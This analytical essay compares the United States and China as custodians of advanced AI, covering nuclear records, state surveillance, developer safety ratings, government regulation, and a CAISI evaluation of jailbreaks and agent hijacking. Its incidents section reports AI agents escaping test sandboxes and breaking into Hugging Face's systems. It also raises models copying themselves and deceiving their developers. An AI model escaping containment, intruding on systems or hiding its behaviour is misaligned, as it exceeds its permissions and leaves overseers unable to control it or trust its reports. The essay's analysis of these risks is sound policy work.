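China's promise not to strike first deserves some credit because its arsenal was consistent with that promise for decades. A few hundred warheads in storage can be used to retaliate but are nearly useless for a surprise attack. China also held back in ways that poverty doesn't explain. Kristensen and Korda report that it could have put several warheads on one missile from the early 1980s but did not until 2014, and that it still seems to have fewer such missiles than it could.

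SIPRI's estimate of China's nuclear arsenal rose from about 350 warheads in 2022 to 600 in 2025 and 620 in 2026. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, though nobody has shown publicly that those missiles carry warheads. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia. It is also building a warning system of satellites and radars that would let it fire its missiles before incoming ones land. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, the satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds, and an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes.

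China repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first in an official paper in November 2025. Launching on warning would not strictly break that promise, since the other side would already have fired. But if the warning were false, as one was in the United States in 1979, China would unintentionally be the first to use nuclear weapons. China may be expanding its arsenal only because it fears that American missiles and missile defenses could stop a small force from retaliating, but the expansion also gives it options it didn't have when it made the promise. A state's promises are easier to believe when its equipment would make them hard to break, and China's equipment now makes its promise easier to break than it used to be.

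### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in China's far west, is home to about 25 million people, nearly half of them Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim. After riots in 2009 and several deadly attacks by Uyghur militants, the government began to monitor the whole population. Police collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents, put up cameras and checkpoints, and fed the data into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officials used with the platform. The app sent them instructions to investigate people for behavior such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or no longer using a smartphone.

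Leaked documents show that in one week in June 2017, the platform marked 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and arrested another 706. Researchers estimate that the camps held around a million people at their peak. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity. The government calls the program counterterrorism and job training, and said in late 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. It seems to have closed many camps, but it also moved large numbers of people into ordinary prisons.

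Chinese companies sell similar equipment abroad. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 2019, and 32 that used technology from American ones. Police can use the same camera system to find a stolen car or a dissident, so these figures are better evidence of how widely the tools have spread than of how governments use them. American companies also played a part in the Xinjiang case. A 2025 Associated Press investigation found that several had sold technology that helped build China's policing systems.

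### Surveillance by the United States

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of secret documents. They showed that the agency had been collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, times and lengths but not what people said. Another program obtained foreigners' emails and messages from American internet companies. The NSA had also eavesdropped on allied leaders, apparently including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel.

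The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, reviewed the phone program in 2014 and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the program illegal, and Congress ended the bulk collection within a month. The NSA stopped using the smaller program that replaced it in 2019.

China and the United States differ more in what they did with surveillance data than in how much they collected. The NSA held phone records on more people than live in Xinjiang. Chinese officials used their data to choose people to lock up without trial, often because of their religion or their contacts abroad. Nobody has found anything similar in the NSA phone program. But the United States has used surveillance against dissent. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a letter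 that seemed to urge him to kill himself. More recently, FBI staff improperly searched the foreign intelligence database for information on protesters and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Neither government revealed its program voluntarily. Three months before Snowden's leak, the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he lives in Russia. But American newspapers could print the documents he leaked, and Americans could sue. People in Xinjiang have no such remedy, and the documents about the camps could appear only abroad. Chinese officials controlled information in the same way in the first weeks of Covid-19.

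The United States did correct its surveillance practices, but mostly to the benefit of Americans. The NSA used its power to get messages from internet companies against about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013 and about 269,000 in 2023. New rules gave foreigners some formal protections, but Congress renewed the underlying law in 2018 and again in 2024. The case strongly supports the claim that the United States would be the safer holder of AI for its own citizens, but it is much weaker evidence of how the country would treat everyone else.

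### Who decides which states are responsible

Some scholars distrust sorting states into responsible and irresponsible ones. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork among American bomb designers, examined the usual reasons for saying that poorer countries can't be trusted with the bomb: they can't afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, their technology is unsafe, and their leaders are too rash. He found American examples of each problem. The United States had spent vast sums on nuclear weapons while many Americans were poor, come close to war over Cuba, dropped bombs by accident, and threatened to use them in crises. He concluded that Western writers were describing dangers of nuclear weapons in general as if they were defects of foreigners.

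*State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics* (Considine and Souter, 2021) describes "responsibility" partly as a label states use to claim they are fit to own nuclear weapons. Each state picks the standard that suits it. China emphasizes its promise not to strike first, Britain its small arsenal, India its record of not spreading the technology, and the United States its careful management of nuclear materials. When 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, the United States, Britain and France rejected it, citing a "common responsibility" for collective security.

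India shows how a state can come to be called responsible. It built its bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States punished it for its tests in 1998. In 2005 President George W. Bush declared it a responsible nuclear state because he wanted India as a partner. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarizes research by Runa Das, who found that American officials still described India as a country that needed watching, and that Indian officials talked about Pakistan in much the same way.

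The Non-Proliferation Treaty of the 1960s allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons while promising to negotiate about giving them up. The political scientist William Walker, quoted in Egeland's *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (2021), used Truman's word when he wrote that this arrangement depended on seeing the five countries' weapons as a "temporary trust". More than 50 years later, all five still have them and are modernizing them. Egeland argues that talk of gradual, responsible progress has helped to keep things as they are. Walker worried about this too, and Considine and Souter report that he compared nuclear states that behave well to alcoholics who avoid giving up drink by showing that they can control it.

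A more radical version of the criticism would apply even to a perfect custodian. Considine and Souter use the example of a slave who is unfree even though his master never interferes with him, because the master could start at any time. On this view, states with nuclear weapons dominate everyone else even if they never use them, because very few people make that decision and nobody else can stop them. A critic could say the same of a country with a decisive lead in AI, however kind its government.

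These are good reasons to reject the label, but some states still behave more responsibly than others. Walker and the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler suggest judging nuclear states by their reliability and their ability to keep their weapons safe. It is just as easy to ask whether a country has killed people with the technology, whether it has helped others to acquire it, whether it keeps its promises when they become inconvenient, and whether it tells its victims what happened and compensates them. These tests don't depend on which country is applying them, and a friendly country can fail them. In March 2022, for example, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The label that Bush gave India was no help in judging how well its officers controlled their missiles.

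Gusterson's comparison itself depends on common standards, because he could show that Western writers were inconsistent only by holding both sides to the same ones. By those standards, the United States does worse on using the bomb and on the number of people its testing harmed, as far as anyone can tell. China does worse on spreading the bomb, on openness about its victims and on surveillance at home. The critics are right that the countries with the weapons shouldn't be the only ones to weigh these failings against each other.

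### Mistakes in reading a record

Two cases are a small sample, and choosing different ones would change the comparison. President Nixon unilaterally ended America's biological weapons program in 1969, and including that decision would improve the American record. Including the herbicides that American planes sprayed over Vietnam would worsen it. Nuclear weapons are also an odd comparison for AI because governments built and owned them from the start.

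The choice of dates matters as much as the choice of cases. If the American record starts on 6 August 1945, it includes the only nuclear attacks in history, but if it starts four days later, it shows a country that had the bomb to itself for four years and never used it. China looks reckless in the early 1980s, when it was helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and restrained in the 1990s and 2000s, when it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept a small arsenal. Since 2022 that arsenal has grown by more than three-quarters. The safest approach is to choose the tests first and then apply them to the whole time that each country has held the technology.

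The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence that the nuclear powers are careful than people tend to think. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would still be 44 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be 19 percent. So the world could easily have been running a risk that nobody would accept from an airline or a power station, and avoided war by luck. Egeland points to research on close calls which found that luck did play a part. In addition, if a large nuclear war had happened, few people would be left to study the great powers' record. The luck also can't be attributed to any one country, because American and Soviet safety each depended on the other side's officers staying calm during false alarms.

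The United States and China have not had the same chances to do harm, and this is the hardest source of error to correct when comparing their records. As with its record in war, China's nuclear restraint may partly reflect a lack of means, since it has never had a monopoly on a decisive weapon. Dividing the harm by the number of warheads, or by years of great power, wouldn't correct for this, because nobody knows how a country's behavior changes as its power grows. It is more useful to look for moments when a state could have done harm fairly easily and chose not to. Truman's order of 10 August 1945 is one example, since the next bomb was nearly ready and Japan could not have retaliated. China's long delay in putting several warheads on its missiles is another. Xinjiang is a counterexample, because China used its complete power there against people who could not fight back.

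## Judging who would keep advanced AI under control

A state's ability to keep AI under control has little to do with how well it treats people. A well-meaning government can lose control of a system that its engineers don't understand, and a repressive one may watch its engineers closely enough to keep control. If AI did escape human control, the harm would hardly depend on whether the country that built it held fair elections. Judging a state's ability to keep control requires evidence about how AI companies work, how their systems have behaved, and what each government does about the danger.

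Loss of control is also different from misuse. A model that helps a criminal write malware is doing what its user asked, whereas a model that is out of control might break into a computer nobody told it to touch. Most published figures comparing American and Chinese models measure misuse, but people often quote them as evidence of which country is more likely to lose control.

### What the companies test and publish

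Anthropic says that only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figure leaves out tests whose results weren't published. In 2025 Vincent Chow of the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to attack computers, but had not published the results. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that keeps its results private is as careful as one that publishes them.

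The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and covers much more than publication. The institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, opposes a race to superintelligence by anyone, so it has little reason to favor either country. Seven reviewers, one of them the head of a safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall scores below are on a scale from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing catastrophes such as loss of control.

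| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US (based in London) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
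| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8, well above the three Chinese companies' average of about 0.7. But one careless company might be enough to cause a loss of control, so a country's worst developer may matter more than its average. By that measure the two countries are nearly level, since xAI scored only slightly higher than DeepSeek and lower than Z.ai and Alibaba. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, the category closest to loss of control.

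The index also rewards openness: ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Still, none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The American companies have frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

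Chinese companies have also failed to keep safety promises. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, reports that none of those that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy. The most careful published work in China came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, which developed a detailed risk framework with the safety group Concordia AI and published test results alongside it.

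### Tests of the models

The most quoted figure comes from CAISI, part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. In September 2025 CAISI tested several models with a common jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. NIST reported that with the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

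Two facts affect how much the test proves. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that CAISI carried it out under President Trump's AI Action Plan, so a US agency was testing a product from a competing country. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the testers ran the model weights on their own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the results don't reflect any extra filters on its website. But anyone can download the models and run them without those filters, so the test does describe what a criminal could use.

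Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore and no stake in an American win, found much the same when it tested models from 15 leading developers in 2025. According to its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families scored above 80 on every test of safeguards. Concordia also tested honesty, which has more to do with loss of control because a dishonest model might mislead its developers about what it can do or has done. Only four models scored above 80 on honesty, and 30 percent of those tested scored below 50.

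The DeepSeek figure is more than a year old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives a more mixed picture of a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they gave it ten agent tasks that involved building attacks on software flaws, without saying that the purpose was malicious. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

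CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. In the 2025 test, agents built on DeepSeek's best model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new ones, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. The comparison of 94 against 8 covers only one Chinese company's models from 2025, so it does not describe the current state of Chinese AI.

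Outsiders may soon learn less from the tests, since CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The tests also don't settle who would keep advanced AI under control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced new results under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety" was stagnating. Better refusals in either country are therefore weak evidence of better control.

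### Models that nobody can recall

The clearest difference in company practice is that Chinese developers tend to release their best models with open weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that have released highly capable systems this way. If Anthropic discovers that a model behaves dangerously, it can switch the model off for everyone, but DeepSeek could only publish a warning a month after release, because other people would already have copies of the weights.

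Openness allows outside inspection and also helps defenders. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to work out what had happened because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

On balance, though, open release makes a loss of control harder to reverse, and the danger grows as the models improve. Some Chinese companies seem to be responding. Concordia AI's headlines from the autumn of 2026 mention a staged release of GLM-5.3 and new limits on what Moonshot's Kimi models will do in cyberattacks. Others are not changing their approach. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the big AI conference in Shanghai, says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and plans to stay open-weight.

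### What the 2026 incidents show

So far the evidence favors American companies, with reservations. The incidents of 2026 count against them, because the best-known cases of AI agents reaching real systems without permission are American. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large online library of AI models. Amodei admits that Anthropic and others have had milder incidents.

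These incidents could mean that American companies control their systems badly, that their systems are capable enough to escape, or that such incidents become public in the United States but not in China.

Poor control is certainly part of the explanation, since OpenAI's agents did get out. The company had just shared the top grade for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index and ranked first in that category. That grade was based on evidence up to 3 June, and the break-in came the following month. A company can evidently run more tests than its rivals and still fail to contain its own agents. But the incident doesn't show that Chinese companies would have done better with the same system.

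Chinese developers may never have had such an incident. In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models often did. A model that can't break into a well-defended company won't do so by accident. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, drew the same conclusion in September. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier*, he told reporters that Chinese developers may be unable to perceive the risks that American developers do, and that they "may need to speed up their pace" until they feel those risks too. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agrees with his premise.

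Xu's premise fits the test results, but his advice is strange, because a company can learn from someone else's accident without building a dangerous system itself. Huawei is also China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment and would profit if developers sped up, although Xu said the company already couldn't meet demand.

Chinese systems show signs of the same tendencies, but with less skill. In August, Kimi K3 got around a British AI Security Institute sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint describes what seems to be the same episode but credits the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security. The columnist also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that calls the behavior of agents potentially "untrustworthy". Chinese companies are putting a larger share of their resources into agents than American companies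 are, so their systems will have many chances to behave this way.

Disclosure is harder to assess. Hugging Face was free to announce the July break-in. OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet after that, and has since promised to report unexpected model behavior regularly. A Chinese company whose agents did something similar would have to tell the authorities, but might never tell the public. Suppose there had been four such incidents in China, each with a 25 percent chance of becoming known abroad. The chance that foreigners would have heard of none of them is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent. The 25 percent figure is invented, but the example shows that China could have had several accidents without foreigners hearing of any.

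Of the three explanations, greater capability probably accounts for most of the difference between the countries, because independent testers have measured it. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind, they should reach the level of OpenAI's July agents between January and April 2027. If Chinese companies then run agents that strong on a large scale for a year without an incident, and outside testers can check, that would be good evidence that China controls AI better, but nobody has such evidence today.

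### What the two governments require

China regulates AI more than the United States does, but much of that regulation addresses issues other than loss of control. Its binding rules include requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that these rules, together with voluntary national standards, held Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. New rules on human-like chatbots ban virtual partners and family members for minors, but according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version dropped requirements that companies would have found hard to meet.

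Beijing has mostly issued guidance on loss of control. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the direction of the internet regulator. The 2024 version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, says in its preface that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. A new appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

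Few Western governments have written anything so direct. But the document is not a law, and it also calls AI development the "first priority". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the 2025 version, explains that the regulator had avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and was using the yearly updates to keep its influence. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI safety, but the new article gives developers no new obligations, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

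China has begun moving toward stricter regulation of advanced AI. In May 2026 its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by AI agents. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. *The Standard* reports that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state think tank had already added frontier risks to the benchmark it uses to test models in February. How strict the regime becomes will depend on the standard and on who checks compliance.

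In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. On loss of control, California's law is arguably stricter than anything yet in force in China, though it caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

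The federal government has been reluctant to add rules of its own. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) attributed slow preparations against AI-driven cyberattacks to infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

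But the federal government can act quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The department used its power over exports, which Congress did not create with runaway AI in mind. An American government can therefore stop a leading company's product without waiting for a new law, but officials might not recognize a loss of control in time, or might not order a halt if they thought China was about to catch up.

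### The argument that the party would stop a rogue AI sooner

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, suggested a reason to trust Beijing more on the specific danger of losing control of AI. A writer on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning, developed the argument in 2026. The argument is that the Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, and an AI that nobody could control would threaten that power as an invading army would. The party would therefore place officials in companies and agencies to look for signs of such a system, and would shut it down whatever the cost to business. This argument doesn't require a good opinion of the party's motives, and is stronger for people who have a low one.

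Some of China's behavior supports the view that it would keep advanced AI under control. It told companies to hold off on American chips that would have helped them catch up, and its courts have sided with workers whose employers replaced them with AI. A government that cared only about winning would probably have done neither. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and officials have warned publicly about models that escape from test environments. The party is also able to impose controls, since it already supervises company bosses closely and needn't fear a lawsuit if it closes a data center. On this view, the American government would be slow to interfere with private companies and might wait for a public scandal before acting.

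The argument's first step is incomplete, however, because a party that wants to stay in power has reason to want AI as well as fear it. Obedient AI would be the best instrument of control it has ever had. Xi's phrase doesn't settle which reason will matter more. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, one contributor connects Xi's speech with an essay in the party's main theory journal that defines "human control" broadly, including the preservation of human judgment and power. A leader could hold that view and still be concerned mainly with who gives AI its orders.

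Chinese officials have also treated American alarm as a trick. When American executives called for slower AI development in September, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to keep the United States dominant, and a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", CNA reported. These statements may be only diplomacy, because Chinese regulators were writing about the same dangers that month. But officials who have heard the party dismiss a risk in public will be more reluctant to report it.

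Open-weight models are an even bigger problem for Shih's argument. A government determined to be able to stop any dangerous AI would not let its companies release their best models for anyone to download. The party has allowed this for years, even at a company it partly owns. Either it doesn't yet think these models are dangerous, and it may be right, or it values their commercial and diplomatic benefits more than the power to recall them. A tighter policy on open release would be the best sign that Shih is right.

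### Whether bad news would reach the top

Even a ruler ready to stop a rogue AI has to hear about it first. Covid-19 shows how, in China, a warning can fail to reach the top. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to Beijing. When doctors in Wuhan began to see a strange pneumonia in December 2019, local officials told hospitals to report to them first. On 30 December an eye doctor, Li Wenliang, warned colleagues in a private chat. The police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumors.

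Wuhan announced no new cases for much of early January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings. On 14 January national health officials privately told their provincial counterparts that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. They did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

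Shih's supporters can point to the speed of that last step, which few other governments could have matched, while his critics can point to the three weeks before it. An engineer who notices that a model has copied itself to an outside server would have to decide whether to report it, as Wuhan's hospitals did, with a company's reputation and perhaps a local government's investment at risk. The rules may require a report, but China also had a reporting system in 2019, and a model that can copy itself in hours could make many copies during another three-week delay.

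Officials everywhere hide bad news. In February 2020 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu while playing it down in public, and Woodward didn't publish this until September. But the United States had more people who could find things out and speak without permission. Also in February, flu researchers in Seattle tested their samples for the virus without federal approval and discovered that it was already spreading in the area.

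Whistleblowers and a free press also give Americans some protection against secrecy about AI. An Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and warned that people building AI believe it could "kill us all", and newspapers around the world reported the warning. The Future of Life Institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. But it also criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops someone from criticizing the company, so American employees can't count on being free to talk. Whistleblowers can also reveal only what someone has noticed, so if a model hides its behavior well enough to fool its developers, the press can't report it until the damage appears.

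Which system would do better depends on how a loss of control would unfold, which we can only guess. The American system would have the advantage if the warning signs were visible for months and the hard part was getting powerful people to admit them, because employees, victims and reporters could all raise the alarm. China might do better if the signs were obvious and the hard part was forcing rich companies to stop at once, at least with models it had not already given away. The incidents so far look more like the first case, since developers did not at first know what their agents were doing.

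Each country also has to learn about the other's accidents. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Mint columnist is skeptical because Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. Such a channel also works only after something has gone wrong and someone has decided to report it, so the columnist would prefer that companies and researchers exchange information directly.

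## Comparing what each would do with lasting power

Suppose engineers keep advanced AI under control and it gives one state a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could no longer threaten that state, and its own citizens might be unable to remove its leaders. How everyone lives would then depend mostly on what those leaders want, because little else would restrain them.

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, LessWrong user Tomás B. (2025) asked why so many people assume that AGI under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would be worse than AGI under the US government. Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve a great power's national interest, and wanted to know what a non-citizen could expect from each country. The post's 87 comments cover most of the arguments on both sides.

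### Life under each state's AI

America's case is strongest on rights and dissent. Erich Grunewald, replying to Tomás B., pointed out that voters, courts, journalists and nonprofits could resist someone who tried to use an early AGI to concentrate power. Tomás B. wasn't sure that Americans are freer overall, since freedom might also include safe streets, competent local government and permission to build things. That is a fair point about life today, but AI powerful enough to give a state lasting supremacy would probably make housing and safety easy to provide in either country, and the difference in what people may say would remain.

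Opinions are more evenly divided on wealth. One commenter expected the party to share the gains from AI more equally, and considered this at least 100 times as important as free speech. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi Jinping opposes "welfarism", which Xi thinks makes people lazy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would depend, like pensioners, on whatever the state or the owners of AI chose to give them. How a country treats its pensioners is therefore a useful clue. China's basic pension, which most old people in the countryside rely on, averages a little over 200 yuan (about $30) a month. Retired city employees get roughly 15 times as much. The United States has more generous pensions, but about 27 million of its people have no health insurance. Neither record suggests that the government would share the gains from AI equally. Wagner thinks American voters who lost their jobs would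 quickly demand a new system, which is plausible as long as their votes still count.

Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work or taxes. Qatar's ruling family can't lose an election, yet it gives citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs. Foreign workers, who make up most of the population, get far less. Rulers with plenty of money can apparently be generous to the people they regard as their own, so it matters whom a Chinese or American government would regard that way.

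The case against China on minorities starts with the camps in Xinjiang. But the Communist Party has ruled more than 100 million people from ethnic minorities for decades, and even in Xinjiang it seems to have aimed at forced assimilation rather than extermination. Nothing in China's record supports one commenter's suggestion that an AI loyal to the Han Chinese might kill everyone else. The same commenter argued more convincingly that Americans have family origins in almost every country, so most foreigners would have some people inside the United States who cared about them.

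A commenter called Ben drew a distinction that matters to people abroad, between values a country holds for itself and values it thinks everyone should hold. A China that believed its system suited only China might leave other countries alone if they did it no harm. Americans tend to think democracy is right for everybody, so an all-powerful America might try to remake countries that had never threatened it. Ben preferred American values but thought they made world domination by one power more likely.

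But China also claims authority beyond its borders. Its 2020 security law for Hong Kong covers acts by anyone, anywhere, and the city's police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for activists living overseas.

The United States and China have each held almost complete power over another people, and how they used it is also evidence. After Japan surrendered in 1945, American officials took about a week to draft a new constitution for it that guaranteed women equal rights and set up an elected government. The occupation ended in 1952, although the United States kept its bases, and kept Okinawa until 1972. China took control of Tibet in 1951 under an agreement that promised to leave its political system alone. The Dalai Lama fled after an uprising in 1959, and Beijing has ruled Tibet directly ever since. These cases favor America, but it had also conquered the Philippines at the turn of the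 century, in a war that killed at least 200,000 civilians, and did not grant independence until 1946. It also had a practical reason to be generous in Japan, because it wanted an ally against the Soviet Union, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need allies.

### Whether repression would ease once power was secure

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) tries to imagine a Chinese victory in detail. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. OscarD works on international AI governance but says he has no special expertise on China. He reasons roughly as a utilitarian, valuing democracy and rights only for their effect on how well lives go.

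His most surprising claim is that repression might ease. He argues that rulers govern harshly when they fear losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the party, and tiny drones could disable anyone who turned violent, the party would have less reason to punish people for what they said. He tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than China has now.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a bolder version of this argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Alexander says Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with godlike technology. He adds that there would be so much wealth that dividing it would hardly matter. Any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let people enjoy themselves, and he thinks Xi, then-President Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that low standard.

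Fear explains much repression, but rulers also coerce people to impose their views about how people ought to live, and a ruler with perfect security would be freer to do so. From about 1980 to 2015, China limited most couples to one or two children because its leaders thought a smaller population would make the country richer. In 1983 alone, the campaign sterilized about 20 million people, many under pressure or by force. In 2021, the government restricted children to three hours of online games a week, although their playing did not threaten the party. American states also sterilized more than 60,000 people in the 20th century whom officials considered unfit to have children, and the Supreme Court allowed it in 1927.

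OscarD admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. He expects nearly everyone in a party-led future to be culturally Han, partly because the state may have assimilated minorities by force. Persecution would then affect such a small share of the population that it would hardly lower average welfare. He doesn't discuss the problem that, under this method, a government improves its score by eliminating a persecuted culture.

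He also argues that a centrally planned economy might work better with superintelligence. Past planners failed because no office could gather all the information that prices carry. A superintelligent planner might be able to gather it, and would at least avoid another Great Leap Forward. For these reasons, he expects people in a party-led future to have fairly good lives on average.

### Pluralism and moral progress

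OscarD still prefers an American lead because he thinks a fairly good future would fall far short of the best one possible. Over the past few centuries, people have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, minorities and animals. Today's morality is presumably still wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. A society where people can argue for strange ideas is more likely to find those mistakes than one where a few leaders decide what is true. If humanity settles other planets, he adds, the difference between a pretty good civilization and an excellent one could be enormous.

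The weak part of this argument is his claim that most moral progress began in the West. When a reader asked for evidence, he said the claim was more of an impression. Another commenter pointed to Mohism, a Chinese school of thought from the fifth century BC, which taught people to care impartially for everyone and to judge policies by their benefits. Mohism resembled utilitarianism, which European philosophers developed more than 2,000 years later.

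Mohism supports his argument about pluralism. It flourished when China consisted of rival states whose rulers competed for advisers, and it faded after a single emperor united the country in 221 BC. Taiwan, which OscarD himself mentions, suggests the same. It shares much of the mainland's culture, but it became a democracy and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage. So political freedom seems to matter more than whether a country is Western. This also counts against an American world empire, which would leave fewer independent countries to try different ideas.

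Democracies do not always welcome new moral ideas either. OscarD expects Western countries to do more for animals, but one reader thought China might adopt meat alternatives more easily because the subject is less political there. Several American states have banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells.

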